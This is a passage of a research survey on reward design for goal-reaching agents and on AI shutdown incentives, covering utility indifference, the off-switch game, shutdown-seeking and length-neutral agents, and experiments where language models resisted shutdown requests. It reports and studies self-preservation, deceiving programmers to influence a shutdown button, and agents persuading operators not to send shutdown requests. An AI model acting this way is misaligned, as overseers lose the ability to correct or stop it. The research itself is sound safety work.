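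Grześ also applies this to time limits. The state an agent is in when time runs out gets a potential of zero in that episode, but can keep its usual potential in others. Otherwise an agent could collect most of the bonus for finishing by standing next to the goal when time ran out. If the time limit exists only in training, and the program adds an estimate of what would have followed, the state should keep its usual potential because the task hasn't ended.

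### Why shaping doesn't repair a bad objective

Shaping can't help if stalling already ranks first, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose waiting has a cost of 0, delivery takes the robot one step and has a cost of 10, and γ = 0.99. To encourage delivery, the designer gives the depot a potential of −20 and the goal a potential of 0.

| Policy | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
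|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0.2 per step, or 20 in all | 20 |

Waiting is still better by 10. Each step of waiting earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2, and over an endless wait these bonuses add up to the same amount as the bonus for delivering.

Without discounting, the same potential makes the robot deliver. Waiting earns no bonus, so it is worth 0, while delivery is worth 10. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Klassen explains that when γ = 1 the theorem assumes every policy reaches the end. Here the potential acts as a one-off reward for finishing, like the one an optimal stopping problem needs. As with any undiscounted reward for delivery, the robot still has no reason to hurry. A loop that earns a credit at each step also remains worth repeating, because the bonuses around it add up to zero.

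Wiewiora (2011) helps explain the difference by proving that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the starting guess. With discounting, the guess affects how fast the agent learns but not what it should finally do. If there is no discounting and waiting is free, the guess can determine whether the robot delivers, as it did in value iteration.

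### Limiting the expected time

A designer can limit the time an agent takes to reach the goal instead of penalising each step. Tarbouriech and colleagues do this for problems where some steps have zero cost. They compare only policies whose expected time to the goal, from every state, is at most θ times the shortest possible expected time. If the fastest trip from the depot takes ten steps, θ = 2 allows an average of 20. The limit excludes the policy "always wait" for any finite θ.

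A time limit can cause haste too. With the two routes above, the shortest time is 10 steps, so the robot may take the careful route only if θ is at least 10. The advantage is that the designer chooses a number of steps directly and doesn't have to work out which δ would produce it.

To apply the limit, the designer needs to know how quickly the agent could finish, which depends on transition probabilities that may be unknown. Tarbouriech and colleagues first collect data to find an upper estimate D̂ of the shortest expected time from the worst starting state. They then raise every cost below

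ν = ε/(2θD̂)

to ν, where ε is the error in cost that the designer will accept. A policy within the limit takes at most θD̂ steps, so the change adds at most ε/2 to its cost. With D̂ = 10, θ = 2 and ε = 1, every step costs at least 0.025. In practice, then, their algorithm turns the time limit back into a step cost.

The policy the algorithm returns is guaranteed to have a cost at most ε above that of the best policy within the limit. The returned policy may itself be slower than the limit allows if its cost is low enough. A designer who needs deliveries within 20 steps therefore has to check its expected time separately.

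Chen and colleagues require the expected number of steps to the goal to be at most T from every state. If T is too low, no policy qualifies, as when the limit is eight steps but the trip takes ten. If T is high enough for some policies but not for the cheapest one that finishes, the best policy may choose actions at random. Their example has one state and two actions. The first costs 1 and reaches the goal at once. The second is free but succeeds only a third of the time, so using it alone takes three steps on average. With a limit of two steps, the best policy chooses the free action with probability 3/4. It takes two steps on average and has an expected cost of 0.5, half the cost of always taking the first action.

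For the careful and hasty routes, a limit on steps corresponds to a cost per step. With a limit of 55 steps, the robot can toss a coin at the start to choose its route, at an average cost of 6.5. If each step costs 1/30, the two routes tie, so the same coin toss is also optimal. But the step cost alone doesn't determine how often the robot should take each route.

### When the goal may be out of reach

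All these methods assume that a proper policy exists. Suppose the only road to the customer crosses an icy bridge, where the robot has a 1% chance of sliding into a ditch that it can't leave. If every step costs at least 0.01, being stuck in the ditch has an infinite cost, so crossing the bridge has an infinite expected cost. Waiting at the depot for ever also has an infinite cost, so minimising expected cost no longer favours a 99% chance of delivery over no chance.

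*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes a finite penalty D for failure. The obvious way to apply it, adding D when the agent enters a dead end and then stopping the task, can make a state from which the goal is still reachable look worse than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and the only action in a state costs 10.1, leading to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than the dead end's cost of 100.

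They therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying D. The Bellman equation becomes

J(x) = min{ D, min over u of [ g(x,u) + Σ p(y|x,u) J(y) ] }.

This is the same as adding an action that costs D and leads straight to the goal. Every state then has a path to the goal, so a proper policy exists, and the usual algorithms work as long as every policy that never finishes has infinite cost. Free waiting would break this condition and give a robot no reason to take the action that costs D, so the designer still needs a step cost.

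A robot that gives up now also counts as having reached the goal, so a policy can be proper and optimal without delivering anything.

The size of D determines how much risk the agent takes. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + D/2, so it is better than the safe one if D is below 4 and worse if D is above 4. At D = 4 the two are equally good, and the agent could succeed half the time or every time, depending on how its program breaks the tie.

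### Putting success first

Alternatively, a designer can treat failure as worse than any cost. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposes finding the policies most likely to reach the goal, then choosing the one with the lowest average cost. The average covers only successful runs, so it stays finite even if failed runs go on forever. Kolobov and colleagues propose the same rule for tasks such as climbing Mount Everest, where they treat a death as infinitely costly.

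One example shows how far this can differ from minimising ordinary expected cost. The agent has three actions to choose from, and it incurs no further cost once it reaches a dead end.

| Action | Chance of reaching the goal | Ordinary expected cost | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Second | 95% | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| Third | 5% | −0.9 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the ordinary cost picks the third action, because it earns a reward of 1 immediately and usually leads to a dead end with no further cost. Discounting later costs makes almost no difference, since the reward comes at the first step. An agent that puts success first rules out the third action, then picks the first because it has a lower cost than the second.

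This rule also stops the robot from waiting for ever at the depot when it could deliver, whatever the cost of waiting. But it makes the robot accept any increase in cost for the slightest increase in the chance of success. A robot that could deliver 95% of the time at a cost of 10 would accept a cost of 10,000 to raise that chance to 95.1%.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same policies as putting success first. They know of no principled way to find a sufficient penalty in advance, but report that one is usually easy to guess. In 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and solving them with the penalty was at least ten times faster than optimising success and then cost.

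### An exit at a fixed price

Chen and colleagues add an emergency exit that the agent can take from any state at a fixed cost J. This makes learning practical because an agent in an unfamiliar state can leave without first learning its way out. If J is higher than the cost of the best policy, an agent that makes optimistic assumptions about unfamiliar states may never choose the exit, so their algorithm sometimes forces it to leave. The agent must exit when the number of times it has tried an action reaches a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so that it can update its plan, and also after a set number of steps.

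An exit that costs D gives the same equation as a penalty of D, but the result for the customer may be different. Suppose the risky action costs 1 and fails half the time, while the safe action and the exit each cost 3. The agent does best to try the risky action and use the exit if it fails, at an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The customer always gets the parcel if the exit is a courier who collects and delivers it, but only half the time if the exit is a penalty for giving up.

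### How large should the penalty be?

A courier has a market price, but the designer has to choose the penalty for giving up. Suppose there is a probability of 1/2 that the customer has moved away, and the robot doesn't know whether they have. Each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 if the customer still lives there and always fails otherwise. An attempt costs 10, and the actual cost to the company of a failed job is 150.

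After k failed attempts, the probability that the customer still lives there is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), so the next attempt succeeds with half that probability. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success times D is more than 10, which means

D > 20(1 + 2ᵏ).

The robot makes its first attempt if D is above 40, its second if D is above 60, its third if D is above 100 and its fourth if D is above 180. The table shows the maximum number of attempts it will make and the company's average cost, which includes 150 for each failed job regardless of the robot's penalty.

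| Penalty D | Most attempts | Chance of delivery if the customer lives there | Company's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 150 |
| 150 | 3 | 87.5% | 108 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 98.4% | 116 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 99.8% | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 99.998% | 165 |

With a penalty of 30, the robot gives up without trying. The company does best when the penalty equals the real cost of a failed job, 150. With a penalty of a million, which a designer might choose to be safe, the average cost is 165, more than the 150 the company would lose if the robot never set out.

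If the robot put success first, it would never stop trying, because another attempt always slightly raises the chance of delivery. Its successful runs would cost only 20 on average, since a customer who still lives there receives the parcel after an average of two attempts. If the customer has moved away, the robot would go back and forth for ever, and the average for successful runs doesn't include that cost.

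## What does the theory imply about an agent's attitude to shutdown?

An agent that minimises total cost does better with whichever option has the lower cost, shutting down or carrying on. Its attitude to shutdown therefore depends on how much of the task remains and on the cost its objective assigns to shutting down. We can measure that attitude by how much extra cost the agent would accept to prevent a shutdown or to bring one about.

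### A robot with two endings

Suppose the delivery robot, whose trip takes ten moves costing 1 each, also has a second final state, "shut down". Entering that state costs D, and no further costs follow. The owner controls the off switch, but the robot may be able to influence whether the owner uses it.

If waiting adds cost, the lowest-cost way to carry on is to deliver. Delivering from the depot costs 10, so a robot with D = 4 would accept up to 6 in extra cost to bring about a shutdown, and a robot with D = 10 is indifferent. After six moves, delivering costs only 4 more, so the robot with D = 10 would accept up to 6 in extra cost to avoid shutdown, although nothing about the switch has changed.

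| Situation | Cost of carrying on | If D = 4 | If D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the depot, waiting is costly | 10 | Pays up to 6 to shut down | Indifferent |
| After six moves | 4 | Indifferent | Pays up to 6 to avoid shutdown |
| After nine moves | 1 | Pays up to 3 to avoid shutdown | Pays up to 9 to avoid shutdown |
| At the depot, waiting is free | 0 | Pays up to 4 to avoid shutdown | Pays up to 10 to avoid shutdown |

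The robot in the last row is stalling. It resists any shutdown with a positive cost, even though the customer gains nothing when it stays on.

An agent that earns a credit of 1 for each step of waiting resists more strongly. If shutdown has zero cost, the agent would accept a cost of up to 10 to prevent it when γ = 0.9, up to 100 when γ = 0.99, and any finite amount without discounting. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a similar general result, that the more patient an agent is, the greater the costs it will incur to manipulate its shutdown button.

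### Why a fixed shutdown cost can't keep the agent indifferent

Let D(y) be the cost of shutdown in state y, and let q be the probability that the owner shuts the robot down when it arrives there. The robot's actions may affect q. The Bellman equation becomes

J(x) = min over u of [ g(x,u) + Σ p(y|x,u) ( (1 − q) J(y) + q D(y) ) ].

If D(y) = J(y) in every state, the inner bracket equals J(y) whatever q is. The equation is then the same as it is without a switch, so the robot has no reason to change q. If D(y) and J(y) differ in some state, the robot would accept an extra cost of up to the difference multiplied by the change in q to make shutdown there more or less likely. For example, after six moves with D = 10, it would accept an extra cost of up to 3 to cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to zero.

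The agent is therefore indifferent to shutdown throughout the trip only if the shutdown cost, D, equals the remaining cost in every state. For the robot that delivers, D has to fall from 10 at the depot to 9 after one move, 8 after two, and so on. For the robot that stalls at the depot, D has to be zero there.

The designer also has to know whether the agent will finish its task or stall if left on. If waiting is free but the designer's solver started from a high guess, the solver returns 10, the lowest cost of finishing. A designer who therefore sets the shutdown cost D to 10 will expect the agent to be indifferent to shutdown, but an agent that stalls at zero cost would accept up to 10 in extra cost to stay on.

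### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed a correction of this kind, called utility indifference. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed it as a possible way to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a shutdown utility if they press the button and a normal utility otherwise.

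They prove that too low a reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and too high a reward gives it a reason to cause the press. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can deceive them to change this probability to 10% or 90%, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation to 95. The agent then does better by making the press less likely if shutdown is worth less than 88.75, and by making it more likely if shutdown is worth more than 101.25. Between these figures it has no reason to deceive the programmers, and this range shrinks towards 100 as deception takes less away from the value of normal operation.

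A fixed reward that starts inside the range doesn't stay there, because the value of normal operation changes. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which makes normal operation worth more than shutdown. Normal operation also becomes worth more to the delivery robot as it nears the customer.

Their version of utility indifference therefore adds a correction to the shutdown utility:

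f = E[ normal utility if nobody presses ] − E[ shutdown utility if somebody presses ].

Both averages depend on the agent's first action. The correction makes the two cases equally valuable on average, so the agent won't give up anything to influence whether somebody presses the button. Once somebody does, the agent maximises the shutdown utility, because the correction no longer depends on the agent's choice.

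Soares and colleagues found two serious defects. One is that the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. If it writes software for building machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Machines that keep running would lower the shutdown utility, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that loss.

The other defect is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average payoff without a press rises to 10. The correction then raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this can't change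 how the coin lands.

Matching D to the remaining cost in each state avoids this second problem, because shutting down after tails would then be worth the same as carrying on after tails. It doesn't solve the first, because an indifferent robot won't accept any extra cost to keep its switch or to remove it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that a similar version of indifference works if avoiding the button has a slight cost, but fails if the agent would benefit slightly from using the button's parts for something else.

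An indifferent agent also makes no preparations for shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that, until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts as if it were certain nobody will. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this behaviour "effective disbelief" and treats it as a useful goal in its own right. The delivery robot, for example, would not spend 0.01 on a cover to protect the parcel in case the owner switched the robot off in the rain.

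*Human Control* (2023) states assumptions under which utility indifference does work. The person must remain vigilant and able to shut down the agent and any agents it creates, and caution must have no downside. These assumptions mostly rule out the situations in which the defects appear.

### Interrupting a task that continues

Shutdown ends a run, whereas the task continues after an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions in which a person temporarily overrides the agent's actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that they used indifference to build variants of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice in RL Agents and LLMs*, name two suitable algorithms, Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA.

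An example shows why the choice of algorithm matters. The ten-move route has a crossing halfway along, where the owner takes control on half of the robot's visits and drives it back to the depot. A detour of 14 moves avoids the crossing. Ordinary SARSA learns from the actions that actually follow, including the forced ones, so its estimate for the short route satisfies

J = 5 + ½ × 5 + ½ × (5 + J), which gives J = 20.

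The robot therefore learns to take the detour, which also keeps it away from its owner. Q-learning values the crossing by the best action available there rather than the action the owner forced. It estimates 5 from the crossing and 10 for the whole route, so the robot keeps going that way. The owner can still intervene, but the average trip takes 20 moves instead of 14.

This result doesn't automatically carry over to shutdown. Suppose the owner switches the robot off at the crossing half the time, and the program records each shutdown as a true end with no further cost. Q-learning then estimates the cost after reaching the crossing as ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5 instead of 5, so the chance of shutdown makes the route more attractive. The program can restore the estimate to 5 by adding the estimated cost of what would have followed each shutdown, as it would for a time limit that exists only in training.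 This has the same effect as setting D(y) = J(y).

The stalling robot also reacts differently to a shutdown and a pause. It would accept a cost of up to D to avoid a shutdown, but a pause adds no cost because the robot was only waiting.

### The sign of the reward

If the designer doesn't choose a value for shutdown, it usually defaults to zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the consequences for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent no longer observes or acts. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward.

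The sign of the other rewards then determines whether an agent that knows its environment avoids death or seeks it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some reward is still available, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn an agent that preserves itself into one that destroys itself, just as it can change whether an agent prolongs an episode. A designer can prevent this by giving death an explicit value and shifting it along with the other rewards.

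Learning adds another complication, because an agent can't learn from its own death. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to a safe world and one with a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky world a probability of only about 11%, even if it is in that world. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a risky world, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero. An agent that initially takes account of shutdown may therefore stop doing so because it has not yet been shut down.

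They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down if it became capable enough to threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

### Does a step cost make shutdown more welcome?

A step cost that stops an agent from stalling also makes permanent shutdown more attractive to it, because shutdown ends the step costs. Adding δ to every step can't lower the cost of carrying on from any state, while the cost of shutdown, D, stays the same.

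Suppose waiting at the depot is free and shutdown costs D = 4. Without a step cost, the robot stalls and would accept a cost of up to 4 to avoid shutdown. With δ = 0.01, the robot would deliver at a total cost of 10.1 if left running, so it would accept a cost of up to 6.1 to bring shutdown about. A much smaller δ would have almost the same effect, because any step cost that makes the robot finish raises its cost of carrying on by at least Ĵ − J*, which is 10 here.

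A step cost makes shutdown more welcome, but the robot may still want to avoid it. If D = 20, the step cost only reduces the extra cost the robot would accept to avoid shutdown, from 20 to 9.9. And if the step cost still accrues during a pause, it makes pauses less welcome. When δ = 0.01, a pause of 100 steps adds 1 to the robot's total cost, so the robot would accept up to 1 in other costs to avoid the interruption.

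No fixed value of D solves this, because D must be at least 10.1 to keep the robot from seeking shutdown at the depot, but at most 1.01 to keep it from resisting shutdown one move before delivery. If the robot can operate the switch itself, D acts as the penalty for giving up, and with a low D the robot never sets out.

### Do most objectives favour avoiding shutdown?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects this result to shutdown by explaining that an agent entering a shutdown state gives up every other option, because that state can only lead back to itself.

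For example, suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of cases, and this falls to 1% if there are 100 states.

The conclusion depends on treating shutdown like any other state. In shortest path problems, the designer often assigns a positive cost to every step and zero cost to the end state. If shutdown also has zero cost, the optimal choice is to shut down at once, however many other states there are. The theorem describes a large class of reward functions, so a designer still has to calculate the costs for the one in use.

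Krakovna and Kramár (2023) applied a similar argument to agents in situations they never met in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that Krakovna and Kramár treat all reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The resulting function also fits the training data, but it doesn't favour shutdown if the agent is patient enough. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

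Thorstad objects that training affects behaviour in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. By the same reasoning, an agent that has learned to honour familiar shutdown requests may honour unfamiliar ones. This is a strong objection to treating every reward function as equally likely, but experiments are needed to find out how far a particular agent's training carries over.

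Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a distribution over rewards. In Thornley's model, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Its preferences satisfy several standard conditions, such as transitivity, and it cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has manipulated the button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.

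Thorstad replies that an agent's general preferences may differ from its preferences once someone has asked it to stop. A dog would rather eat something it finds in the street, but may drop it when told to. A request is also evidence that carrying on may do harm. The reply works for an agent that cares about people's wishes or about the harm they foresee. The delivery robot's objective contains only movement costs and D, so a request makes no difference to the robot unless it changes one of these.

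### Learning from the off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot's objective is to do what a person wants, but the robot is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or let the person decide. Switching the robot off has a utility of zero.

For example, suppose a delivery is worth 6 to the owner with probability 0.7, but causes 10 in damage with probability 0.3. The owner knows which is true.

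| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 |

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner will stop only the harmful delivery. In the earlier examples, the robot compared D with a known cost of carrying on. Here, the robot learns from the owner's decision whether carrying on is worthwhile.

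The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 4.2 − 7.2e, so the robot does better to act on its own when e is above about 0.42. A robot that is certain the delivery is worth 6 does worse by deferring to an owner who makes any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves two matching results in a more realistic setting, where the robot estimates the person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch, but if the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

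Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection that an agent may be uncertain about what people want and still have the wrong rule for finding out. If its rule is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may investigate which drugs produce the most, and it would probably resist anyone who tried to stop it from administering them. Uncertainty helps only if the agent treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that what it is doing is wrong.

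### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal, with obstacles that people remove once it has done useful work. In shortest-path terms, shutdown is the goal state and the useful work lies on the lowest-cost path to it. The customer could give the delivery robot the code for its off switch. A step cost rules out stalling, so the robot delivers the parcel and shuts down.

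They argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, and that an agent that has shut down can't keep taking extreme measures to ensure its success. The goal of shutdown could also act as a tripwire. If the off switch is in a safe that only a skilled hacker can open, an agent that learns to hack will use that skill to shut itself down.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that such an agent has a reason to make people shut it down, if necessary by causing harm. If delivering costs the robot 10 and behaving so badly that the owner switches it off costs 3, the robot will behave badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slower route to shutdown, for example by reducing the agent's computing power almost to nothing before the final shutdown. If this adds 8 to the cost of misbehaving, the total is 11 and the robot delivers.

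That reply requires the designer to find every shortcut that costs the agent less than the useful work. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a manageable engineering problem, because an agent that finds a shortcut will shut down and the designer can try again. Their view is plausible if the shortcut is harmless, but less plausible if the quickest way to alarm the owner does serious damage. They also accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so an agent built their way may still be hard to correct even though it is easy to turn off.

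### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. The agent chooses at random between runs of different lengths, however much better one is. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility as though it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. This avoids having to match D to the remaining cost, because the agent never weighs an early shutdown against a late one.

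If an agent compares only runs of equal length, a step cost affects its choices only if the run continues after the delivery. If delivery ends the run, runs of equal length incur the same total step cost, so their ranking doesn't change. If the robot stays on after delivery until its owner switches it off, the step cost applies only before delivery, so it favours prompt delivery among runs of equal length. Comparing only runs of equal length doesn't prevent stalling on its own either. If waiting is free, a run spent waiting still costs less than a run of the same length that includes a delivery.

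*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train such agents. The more often an agent has already chosen a length in a series of runs, the less reward it gets for choosing it again. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose at random. The method worked for simple agents on small grids.

Cullen and colleagues extended the experiment to neural networks that collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They measured how randomly the agents chose between run lengths, on a scale where 1 is an even coin toss and a 79:21 split scores about 0.74. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training methods, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 67% and 64% for the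 conventionally trained agents.

They then trained four language models to choose between written plans, and tested whether the models would accept worse work to delay shutdown. In one question, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work that scores 9. It can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but its work will then score 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but the score is lower whichever shutdown occurs, so an agent of the kind Thornley proposes would refuse.

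The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the offer. The small-gain test used similar questions in which accepting raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6.

| Model | Conventional training | Length-neutral training | Small gain, conventional | Small gain, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
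| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still usually paid to delay shutdown. Models choosing more randomly can't explain the whole effect, because randomness could only push the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below 50% on the small-gain test. These figures come from an October 2026 rerun, after the team found that the order of the options had partly caused some of its earlier results.

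Thorstad argues that length neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". If pressing a button would let an agent collect far more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time. The coin score doesn't measure this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and plan to test overall performance. Thornley argues that the loss should be small in practice because agents usually can't choose the length of a run with certainty and can still pursue their goals well at every possible length.

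The proposal doesn't solve the problem of successors either. A reply published with the team's summary concedes that a length-neutral agent would create other agents if this looked worthwhile at every possible length. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

### Do language models accept shutdown during unfinished tasks?

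Most current language models stop when asked, but how often they do depends on the task, the wording and whether they can check who sent the request. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

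An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else, its rate fell to 2%. Thorstad also reports that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions or explaining the reason for the shutdown. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from instructions that set a task but didn't give shutdown any priority.

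*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of unfinished work. It used 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Seven models were tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

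The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't comply. The last two columns come from separate tests without a signature check. In the second of these tests, the researchers hid a false request in the data the model was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
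| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Some failures to stop were reasonable caution about a message from an unknown sender. On Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubts about the sender can't explain every case.

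If shutdown had a fixed cost, as in the two-ending model, an agent should resist it more as the work nears completion. The results only partly support this. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and in 14% of the non-compliant responses the agent's stated reason was that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. This is a weak test because position in a recording only roughly indicates how much work remains.

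The wording of the request also mattered. Models resisted least when it said that the task had been cancelled and their changes wouldn't be used, which fits the theory because they then had little to gain by finishing. On SWE-chat, however, an emergency stop from a human overseer produced almost as little resistance without cancelling the task (0.4%, against 0.3% for the cancellation). Some models treated a warning about their token budget as a deadline for finishing. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

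None of this shows that a language model, or any other trained network, calculates a cost for shutdown. The tests also covered only goals given in the models' instructions. Biyani and colleagues measured only what happened after a shutdown request arrived, so, as they point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.
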